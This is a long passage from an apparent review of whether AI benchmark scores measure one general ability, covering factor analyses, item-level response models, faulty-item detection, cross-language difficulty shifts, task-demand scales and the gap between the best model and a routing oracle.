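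For the four economic benchmarks, the average score explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), in units where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The reduction was clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The other eight benchmarks had a similar average reduction of 0.048, so the result shows that the average score leaves out some information about models in general, not that economic work needs a special ability.

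These results come from ridge regression, a method that predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted much worse than the average score, raising the error by 0.23 and 0.18. These methods were also less accurate than ridge regression when using only the average score, and they often need more than 96 examples to make good use of extra inputs. The linear results are therefore more credible, but the three factors' advantage is not secure because it depends on the prediction method.

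Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks as predictors, so some of the gain for Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example, could come from closely related benchmarks. Zhu did not run the harder test of removing all four economic benchmarks at once.

The three-factor solution gives some idea of what the average leaves out. After date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, as did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. The factor looks more like skill at long tasks with software tools than economic ability, though AA-Omniscience does not fit that description either.

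Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both parallel analysis, which tests whether a second factor is large, and a prediction test, which checks whether extra factors are useful. Zhu also concludes that anyone who makes a claim about what a benchmark measures should state which test it passed. The average score can be an excellent summary and still omit something a buyer would want to know.

### Studies that find more dimensions

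Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. Across four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later models include o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that laboratories stopped taking the same approach and began to specialise.

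The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. Four models are too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer calls the result descriptive. A first-component share of 64% is hard to interpret with so few models, because chance correlations would produce an average share of about 60% even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks. When Krakauer added models to a single sample in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

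A comparison of two earlier periods is somewhat better. With seven models in each period and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the period ending in March 2024 to 77% in the one ending in September 2024. Parallel analysis kept one factor in both periods. It could not have kept a second, because in each period all the later components combined had less variance than the second component alone needed to pass the threshold.

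After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trade some skills for others. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to nearly zero. A model above its expected level on one benchmark must be below it on another. If the leftover variances are equal, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

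Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Removing any one task, or a random 30% of the models, left the factors' directions nearly unchanged.

The choice of eight factors is less certain than the factors' stability suggests. Maimon and colleagues chose the number partly with Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, and partly by requiring the factors to account for 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule doesn't correct for chance correlations, so it would keep about 18 components even if 60 models had unrelated scores on 44 tasks. Two of the eight factors also have no task with a loading above 0.4. Maimon and colleagues say they do not claim to have found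 the one correct number of skills.

The method also makes the factors uncorrelated. Rotating the factors does not change how well they reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One rotation may show a large general factor and several small ones, while another divides the general factor among several skills. Eight uncorrelated factors can therefore describe the same scores as one general factor with smaller ones beneath it.

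Differences in difficulty may also have shaped some of the factors. As with the perfect ladder, tasks can group by how hard they are instead of by the skill they need. The first factor combines a test of paraphrases in news articles with a test of legal contracts. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the two belong together because both are relatively simple and most models score highly on them.

| Study | Data | Rule | Factors kept |
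|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

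The studies with the fewest benchmarks kept one factor, and those with more kept several. A second factor is hard to find among ten or twelve benchmarks, because a factor needs several tests that share something the others lack. Larger samples of models also make smaller factors detectable, since accidental correlations shrink and the eigenvalues expected from random data approach 1. The different factor counts do not directly contradict one another, but none of them is the number of abilities that AI models have.

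### The Claude dimension

Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in the data behind its index. The first principal component captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that contributed most to it. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative for vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark.

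The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and on models that act as agents.

When the first component has only positive weights, every later component must have both positive and negative ones, so negative weights alone are not surprising. The grouping of models by developer is better evidence, because the calculation did not use information about who made each model. However, many cells of the table were empty, and Epoch AI filled them with estimates from the five most similar models. A model that was unusually strong on a test it never took would therefore have received an ordinary score.

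Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model, like model D with its one hard task, may have a low index score despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep the general index's estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but recalculate each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field. Comparing a model's scores across these indices shows how much they depend on the choice of tests.

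### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities at once.

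The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Training early large language models to predict the next word in web text made them better than specialised systems at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, as with the ladder of programming and chemistry tasks. Epoch AI considers the Claude dimension slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one kind of training improved everything. But it notes that such training might also generalise well, in which case the spending would not show which explanation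 is right.

An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test. The usual ranking of models should hold on it in a deep world but could be quite different in a contingent one. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

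Whether benchmarks measure one general capability matters more for predicting future models than for ranking current ones. If scores rise together because developers choose to work on many skills, broad improvement can continue only while developers can pay for each gain. An index fitted to past models would then become less accurate if developers stopped pursuing the same set of skills.

### Adding people to the table

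The single dimension is harder to defend when people take the same tests. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both people and these models, so a success matrix that included both could not be perfectly nested.

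A 2026 extension of the Epoch index estimated four abilities instead of one for each test-taker, including AI models and nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out as an agent, and older question-answering benchmarks. The best models scored above every human tier on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but still below human experts on abstract puzzles.

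The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, but the number and placement of the axes are uncertain. Only 6% of the table's cells contained a score, and repeated runs initially produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that a new model probably improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. The reversal between puzzles and science questions is visible in the raw scores, so it does not depend on these assumptions.

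Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar reversal within one test. People solved about 81% of the picture version of Raven's matrices but about 44% of a text version, whereas AI models did better on the text version. The researchers also compared which test conditions were difficult for people and for models. For two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as closely as people's patterns matched one another. For the other eight, the correlation with people's patterns was near zero or negative.

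A general factor among AI models therefore partly reflects how similar the models are. Nearly all learned from large collections of text, and when a table of scores leaves out people, few of the remaining test-takers are good at pictures and bad at text.

### What average scores cannot show about nesting

Benchmark averages can show a strong factor even when the tasks inside the benchmarks are not nested. Suppose one model solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and another solves 60. The stronger model may have solved all 40 of the tasks that the weaker model solved, or none of them. If the models got these same scores on each of twelve benchmarks, one dimension would fit their averages perfectly, even if they never solved the same task.

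The averages set tighter limits on the overlap when scores are high. If the models solve 80 and 90 of the 100 tasks, at least 70 tasks must be solved by both, so the stronger model solves at least 87.5% of the tasks the weaker one solves. This minimum overlap follows from the totals alone, so it is not evidence of a shared ability.

However, average scores can rule out perfect nesting. If one model scores higher on mathematics and another scores higher on coding, each has solved at least one task that the other failed. Every such reversal is an exception to nesting, although a small one may be due to chance.

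Averaging also makes a weak common factor look strong. Suppose twelve benchmarks each contain 100 tasks, and every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.1. The first component then explains about 10% of the variance across the 1,200 separate tasks. Averaging the same answers within each benchmark gives a correlation of 0.92 between benchmarks, and the first component then explains 92% of the variance.

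Averaging has this effect because it cancels whatever is specific to individual tasks. If those task-specific effects are only luck, the higher share is the better guide to what the models have in common. But averaging also cancels a lasting skill that helps with only one task. Benchmark averages therefore cannot distinguish a model that was lucky on a dangerous task from one that can reliably do it. Making that distinction requires results for single tasks.

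## Studies of single test items

A short calculation shows how averaging turns weakly related questions into closely related benchmarks. Suppose that two benchmarks have 100 questions each, and that any two questions have a correlation of 0.15, whether or not they come from the same benchmark. If every question has a variance of 1, we can find the correlation between the two total scores in three steps:

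1. **Find the variance of each total.** The 100 questions contribute 1 each, and the 100 × 99 ordered pairs of different questions contribute 0.15 each. The sum is 100 + 1,485 = 1,585.
2. **Find the covariance of the two totals.** There are 100 × 100 pairs with one question from each benchmark. Each contributes 0.15, which makes 1,500.
3. **Divide.** The correlation is 1,500 / 1,585, or about 0.95.

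Averaging strengthens whatever a benchmark's questions have in common, which may include a second skill. If questions from different benchmarks had a correlation of 0.12 instead of 0.15, the covariance would fall to 1,200 and the correlation between the benchmarks to 0.76. Averages can therefore reveal a skill that helps slightly with every question in a benchmark, while hiding one that helps a lot with a single question.

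Sha and Zhao compared subject or category scores with scores on single questions and found differences in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models' scores in the 14 subjects have an average rank correlation of 0.95. The effective dimensionality is 1.1 for the subject scores but 6.8 for the single questions. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, shows the opposite pattern. Its second component captures 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% of the variance in single-question scores.

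Averages can correlate very highly and still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 models' answers to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They estimated one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for all others. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but using both predicted unseen answers better than using one. At that correlation, the two abilities rank about 8% of model pairs in opposite orders.

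Choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the models that a ranking for science and mathematics would select. Other subjects supply 78% of the questions, so they dominate the total. Some of the difference may come from near-ties, since many of the 1,000 models were variants of the same few dozen models. Paquin and Jain also argue that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, not reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker, because their nine measures of a question's complexity explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty.

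### Effective dimensionality across 22 benchmarks

Sha and Zhao calculated effective dimensionality for 22 benchmarks in eight domains, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. They recorded each result as a pass or a fail and subtracted each task's pass rate, so that differences in difficulty alone would not count as variation. They then calculated effective dimensionality from the principal components. For the seven benchmarks with graded scores, they used a pass mark of 0.5. Other pass marks changed the effective dimensionality by a factor of up to 2.5.

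The table lists seven of the 22 benchmarks. The last column gives the effective dimensionality expected from one shared dimension plus noise. This is about 1 / [p² + (1 − p)² / R], where p is the first component's share and R is the effective dimensionality of a random matrix of the same size.

| Benchmark | Tasks × models | First-component share | Effective dimensionality | One dimension plus noise |
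|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,000 × 109 | 81.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 301 × 13 | 57.6% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 × 84 | 51.5% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 33.5% | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 36.4% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 34.4% | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 16.5% | 28.9 | 30.9 |

The last two columns nearly match for every benchmark except LiveBench. The large gap between BFCL and BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, therefore mostly shows that results on single BigCodeBench tasks have less in common. It is not evidence that BigCodeBench measures many more abilities. Noise here means anything that tasks do not share, including luck and any skill that helps with only one task.

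The close match does not rule out smaller shared dimensions either, because they barely change effective dimensionality. BigCodeBench's second component accounts for 3.8% of the variance but lowers the expected effective dimensionality only from about 31 to 30. Sha and Zhao tested for such dimensions with a parallel analysis, which compared the components with those from 100 shuffled copies of the results. Eight components exceeded their thresholds. The first was 12 times as large as its threshold, and the eighth was only 3% larger than its own.

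Sha and Zhao also split the models into random halves 50 times and compared the components from each half. The first component had an average correlation of 0.86 between halves and the second 0.69, but the later ones were below 0.5. They conclude that BigCodeBench has eight or nine statistically significant dimensions, of which two or three are reliably reproducible. Even the reproducible ones need not be separate abilities, since a large perfect ladder also has several components that would pass a shuffling test.

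The second component seems to reflect a real specialism. It separated models built for coding, such as Magicoder, from general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek-R1. If we picked one model of each kind at random, their scores on the component would be in the expected order 94% of the time.

Tasks on different topics added little variety. A sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that used the same software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a sample that used seven libraries. Visible features, such as shared libraries and solution length, explained only 10.6% of the variation in the correlations between tasks. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, which they did not measure directly. Some of the rest must be chance, because with only 153 models, even unrelated tasks would typically have a correlation of about 0.06, positive or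 negative.

### SWE-bench and the perfect ladder

SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix reported problems in real software. Two of its versions come close to the values for a large, evenly spaced perfect ladder, which has a first-component share of 61% and an effective dimensionality of 2.5. SWE-bench Multilingual has a share of 57.6% and a dimensionality of 2.9, and SWE-bench Lite has 51.5% and 3.7. The Multilingual version covers only 13 models, but this hardly affects the comparison, because a perfect ladder of that size would have 61% and 2.4.

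These values are compatible with a roughly nested success matrix but do not prove nesting, because neither value depends on whether stronger agents solved every task that weaker agents solved.

The figures also differ from those of an evenly spaced ladder, whose second component has 15% of the variance. For SWE-bench Lite, the squared shares must add up to 1/3.7, or 0.270, and the first component alone contributes 0.515², or 0.265. Even allowing for rounding, the second component can therefore have at most about 9% of the variance. The limit for the Multilingual version is about 10%. One ability could still produce this pattern if an agent's chance of success fell gradually as tasks became harder, because gradual changes weaken the later components of a ladder. One strong ability plus many narrow skills could also produce it.

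LiveBench, which covers several kinds of tasks, must have a larger second component, with at least 8% of the variance. This component could reflect a second ability or the difference between easy and hard tasks that appears in a ladder.

### Similar totals with different successes

Luo and colleagues looked for systematic differences between models with similar totals. They analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, using an extension of the Rasch model that places every model and every question on a two-dimensional map:

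log-odds of success = θ − b − distance between the model and the question.

Two models with the same ability θ can therefore have different chances of answering the same question correctly if one is closer to it on the map. The map comes only from the record of right and wrong answers, so the researchers could check afterwards what neighbouring questions had in common.

In one pair of models with almost the same total, a version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions, so both were right on 2,167, which is 67% of the questions DeepSeek solved. Perfect nesting would require 100%. If the models' successes were unrelated and the questions were equally hard, the figure would be about 56%.

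This disagreement alone does not show that the models have different skills, because the Rasch model also predicts many disagreements between equally able models. But questions with the same correct answer tended to lie close together on the map, even within a single task. In a task about following directions, the 145 questions whose answer was "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer was "Yes" formed another.

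The clearest case was Web of Lies, a set of 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma had exactly the opposite results. The two models solved no question in common, so their pair would score 0 in NODF, even though their totals of 122 and 128 suggest similar ability. Most likely, BgGPT answered "Yes" every time and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No" every time.

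To measure the effect of such habits, Luo and colleagues added a term for how well each model does on questions with a particular correct answer. They measured clustering on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means that all of a question's nearest neighbours have the same correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, clustering fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when they allowed a model's habits to differ between tasks.

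Leaving the new term out of the scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. Half of the models moved at least 61 places. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate, though. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the researchers scored multiple-choice answers first by the probability a model gave to each option's letter, and then by the probability it gave to the option's text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.88 after a similar adjustment to the letter-based scores.

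The scoring method also affected the clusters. With the same prompt, scoring letters instead of text increased the clustering by 0.06. Some exceptions to nesting can therefore come from how an evaluator scores the answers rather than from differences in the models' knowledge.

Answer habits did not explain all the differences between models. In a sample of 100 models, the map improved predictions of unseen answers even after the researchers accounted for each model's results on every combination of task and correct answer. Phi and DeepSeek also differed on some whole tasks. Phi scored 92% on ordering adjectives and DeepSeek scored 56%, but on identifying geometric shapes Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. Differences this large are more likely to reflect separate skills than disagreements on single questions are.

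### Faulty questions

A wrong answer key can also break a nested pattern, because strong models that answer correctly will be marked wrong, while weak models that guess will sometimes be marked right. Paquin and Jain cite an estimated error rate of 6.49% for MMLU's answer key, which would be about 900 questions in the whole test.

In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) use this pattern to find faulty questions. For each pair of questions, they fit a rising function that predicts the results on one from the results on the other, and calculate how much of the variation it explains. This coefficient is negative if models that do better on one question tend to do worse on the other. They then average each question's coefficients over all its pairs and send the questions with the lowest averages to human reviewers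 first.

They tested the method on high-school mathematics questions, the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and five subjects from MMLU. Earlier audits had identified faulty questions in all three. Given one faulty and one sound question chosen at random, the method ranked the faulty one as more suspicious 91%, 87% and 86% of the time, respectively. Ranking questions by their average correlation with the others worked almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from checking whether a question agrees with the rest, not from the new formula.

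Hardy and colleagues also included Loevinger's H for single questions in a comparison of more than 100 statistics. They drew random samples of 200 questions and 50 test-takers and ranked the statistics by how well each one identified the faulty questions. Loevinger's H had an average rank of about 35, and the new coefficient about 13.

These results support treating a badly fitting question as a possible error, but not automatically deleting it. Hardy and colleagues count a question as bad if its key is wrong, its grading is unreliable, its wording is ambiguous, or it requires a skill outside the intended subject. Their coefficient does not distinguish between these causes, and they warn that it may flag too many questions if a benchmark measures several abilities.

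### Models that fail easy questions

Researchers can also look for AI models whose results do not fit the pattern. Psychologists call this person-fit analysis. A person-fit statistic measures how likely a test-taker's exact pattern of right and wrong answers is, compared with what a statistical model predicts for someone of the same ability. A very low value means the test-taker failed too many easy questions and passed too many hard ones.

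In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 71 models and 1,100 medical exam questions, 100 on each of 11 topics. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each topic. Unusual patterns appeared at every level of accuracy but were more common among weak models. Weak models with unusual patterns had often passed several questions that fewer than 20% of all models passed.

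Success rates usually fell as questions became harder. Mistral 7B Instruct passed 73% of the questions in the easiest group and 3% in the hardest. But a version of CodeLlama built for programming passed 9.6% of easy questions and 13.7% of medium ones. Codex-mini, which ranked third overall, passed 88.5% of the easiest group and 98.1% of the next easiest.

Luo, Wu and colleagues suggest that such models respond to the surface form of a question instead of its difficulty, but do not establish the cause. Formatting is another possible cause, because the study told models to reply with a single letter and treated other formats as failures to follow instructions. CodeLlama's overall accuracy was only 14.8%, lower than guessing would achieve on four-option questions. Some of the models listed as unusual had success rates that rose by less than one percentage point between groups, which could easily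 be chance.

Totals also hid differences between topics. GPT-5 had the highest ability in eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, which ranked 12th overall, was nearly one standard deviation ahead of it in communication skills. That topic has the weakest evidence, because before estimating abilities the researchers dropped every question that had little in common with the others on its topic, leaving only 31 of the 100 communication questions.

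Across all topics, the screening kept 645 of the 1,100 questions. Predictions based on those questions were correct for 83.3% of unseen answers, compared with 81.2% for the full set. But the screening also made each topic look more like a single ability. If a dropped question tested a rare medical skill, the final scores would no longer reflect that skill.

### The same questions in other languages

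A success matrix can be nested only if the order of difficulty is roughly the same for all models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether translation changes that order. They gave 102 models the same 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 questions from MMLU in seven languages. They then fitted the Rasch model separately to each language and to each subject area of MMLU.

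The difficulty rankings correlated only moderately between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 for the arithmetic problems and 0.52 for the MMLU questions. Related languages generally had higher correlations. On the arithmetic problems, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues corrected for this before comparing single questions with their English versions. On average, 48.3% of the arithmetic problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions still differed significantly in difficulty. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average change in difficulty was enough to change a model's chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

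A benchmark could therefore look nested when every model is tested in English but much less nested if some are tested in Swahili. A poor translation can make an easy problem hard, so the cause need not be a separate ability for each question. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and difficulty may change less between languages for larger models that perform well in more of them.

### Rating tasks by what they require

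A success matrix can show which questions are hard, but not why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what each question requires before looking at which models solve it. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

The method, called ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for every level. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

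An example from Zhou and colleagues uses only four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability does not make up for it.

To measure a model's ability, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability, then plot the model's success rate against the level of that demand. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and passed 62% of the selected questions. If a benchmark repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its measured ability would stay at 4.3. Testing other models would not change that measurement either.

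The researchers then trained a separate predictor for each AI model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. On familiar kinds of tasks, these predictors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used language models to process the text of the question. They outperformed these alternatives on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

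That figure is hard to interpret without the models' success rates. If a model solves 80% of tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Accurate predictions also do not prove that all 18 scales are necessary, because a single good rating of difficulty might predict many of the same results. Most of the scales had low or moderate correlations across the questions. This shows that the questions make distinct demands, but it does not show that models meet them with distinct abilities.

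The ability profiles give better evidence of separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models from three families and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher in logic, mathematics, learning new concepts and understanding other people. Developers can therefore raise some abilities much more than others. A small reasoning model might solve a logic puzzle that a larger standard model fails, but miss a chemistry question that the larger model answers correctly.

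## Whether a team of models solves more than the best one

A simple test for exceptions to nesting is to compare the best model with an oracle, a hypothetical system that gets credit for every task that any model in the group solved. In a perfectly nested success matrix, the best model solves every task that the others solve, so the oracle solves no more tasks than the best model. If the oracle does solve more, a weaker model solved a task that the best model failed, and the matrix is not perfectly nested.

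A gap of zero does not prove nesting, however. In the specialist version of the four-model example, A solves all four tasks, so the oracle cannot improve on it, even though D solves a task that B and C fail. If we leave A out, a gap appears, because B solves three tasks while B, C and D together solve four. To prove perfect nesting, an evaluator would have to find a gap of zero for every pair of models.

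*Zoom Consistency* (2026) reports results for one such pair on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a computer screen. Of the 1,581 tasks, both models solved 883, only the stronger one solved 383, only the weaker one solved 79, and neither solved 236. With perfect nesting, the 79 would be zero. The stronger model scored 80.1%, and an oracle that always picked the right model for each task would score 85.1%. The stronger model still solved 92% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, so the pair is fairly close to nested.

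### Routers and the oracle

The oracle requires the results in advance. A practical substitute is a router, a program that reads each task and picks a model to answer it. Research on routers has produced the largest collection of oracle gaps.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets. It divides the models into 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows average scores in percent.

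| Who answers | Flagship models, 10 datasets | Small models, 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 65.96 (GPT-5) | 68.01 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Best router | 68.58 | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.16 | 73.10 |
| Oracle | 85.66 | 91.64 |

The oracle beat the best single model by 19.7 points among the flagship models and 23.6 among the small ones. Choosing the best model for each dataset would close only about a sixth of the flagship gap and a fifth of the small-model gap. Most exceptions to nesting therefore occur within datasets, so dataset averages don't show them.

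The gap between the best model and the oracle varies widely between datasets. On LiveMathBench, a mathematics test, GPT-5 scored 82.2% and the oracle 84.3%. On SWE-bench, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 35.3% and the oracle 66.0%. If the 13 models' successes on SWE-bench had been unrelated, the oracle would have scored about 96%. If they had been perfectly nested, it would have scored 35.3%, the same as the best model. The actual score is about halfway between the two.

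Even the best routers scored slightly lower than always using the best model for each dataset. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the better routers were right 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. A model picked at random would have been right at most 15% of the time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found the same limit. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, but the best routers trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points. Ten times more training data, together with larger or retrained text encoders, improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall and rarely learn which model will succeed on a particular question.

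The plateau does not show whether the exceptions are real. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle gap shows that the models have complementary correct answers, but not that any rule could identify them in advance. Routers would fail if the exceptions were luck, because there would be nothing to learn, but they could also fail if two models had lasting strengths that can't be predicted from the text of a question.

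### How chance creates a gap

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, and an evaluator runs it twice. If the runs are independent, both fail on 25% of the tasks, so an oracle that treats the runs as two models scores 75%. The 25-point gap doesn't reflect a difference in ability, because both runs come from the same model.

The effect grows with the number of models. If 20 models guess independently on questions with four options, each scores about 25%, but at least one is right on 99.7% of the questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the best of the small models in LLMRouterBench scored 59.3%, and the small models together had an oracle score of 97.0%. Much of that gap could come from guessing.

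Lu and colleagues checked for chance by asking each model every question ten times and counting the majority result. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap to the best router. This is good evidence that occasional slips do not explain the gap, but a majority rule does not remove chance from questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. If six of the ten answers must be right, a model with a 50% chance on each answer passes 38% of the time, while at least one of two identical copies passes 61% of the time, a gain of 23 points from chance alone.

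### Separating a lasting advantage from luck

Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives formulas that separate the two causes. For a given task, let p₁, p₂ and so on be each model's probability of success. If a chooser knows these probabilities but must pick one model before seeing any answers, its best possible chance of success is

R = the largest of p₁, p₂, p₃, …

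An oracle sees all the answers first. If the models answer independently, the chance that at least one is right is

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The table applies the formulas to two invented pairs of models. Each model scores 50% on average in both cases.

| Pair of models | Best model's average | Average R | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 50% | 75% |
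| Each always solves the half of the tasks that the other always fails | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The average of R minus the best model's average is the repeatable advantage of choosing the right model for each task. The average of U minus the average of R is the amount that seeing the answers adds to the oracle's score. The gap between the oracle and the best model is entirely luck in the first pair and entirely repeatable in the second.

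Under the Rasch model, which assumes a single ability, the strongest model has the highest chance of success on every task, so a team has no repeatable advantage over it. The ordinary oracle gap can still be large, because the strongest model will sometimes fail where a weaker one succeeds. A repeatable advantage, unlike a large ordinary gap, would therefore be evidence against the Rasch model. Finding no such advantage would not prove that there is one ability, because separate skills that rise together would give the same result.

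The formula for U assumes that the models succeed or fail independently of each other. If two models each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% if they always succeed on the same occasions and 100% if they never do. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the formula is correct if the evaluator generates each model's answers separately.

Chen applied the formulas to 11 open models that had each answered every question 30 times. The figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

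| Test | Average R | Average U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 98.98 | 99.35 | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 87.71 | 91.26 | 3.54 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.69 | 87.79 | 5.10 |

The team's gain over the best single model came from 13 of 500 questions on GSM8K, 113 of 500 on MATH-500 and 73 of 198 on GPQA Diamond. On most of the other questions, at least one model was right all 30 times. The gain on GPQA Diamond was 5.1 points, or as much as 6.6 with a different scoring method.

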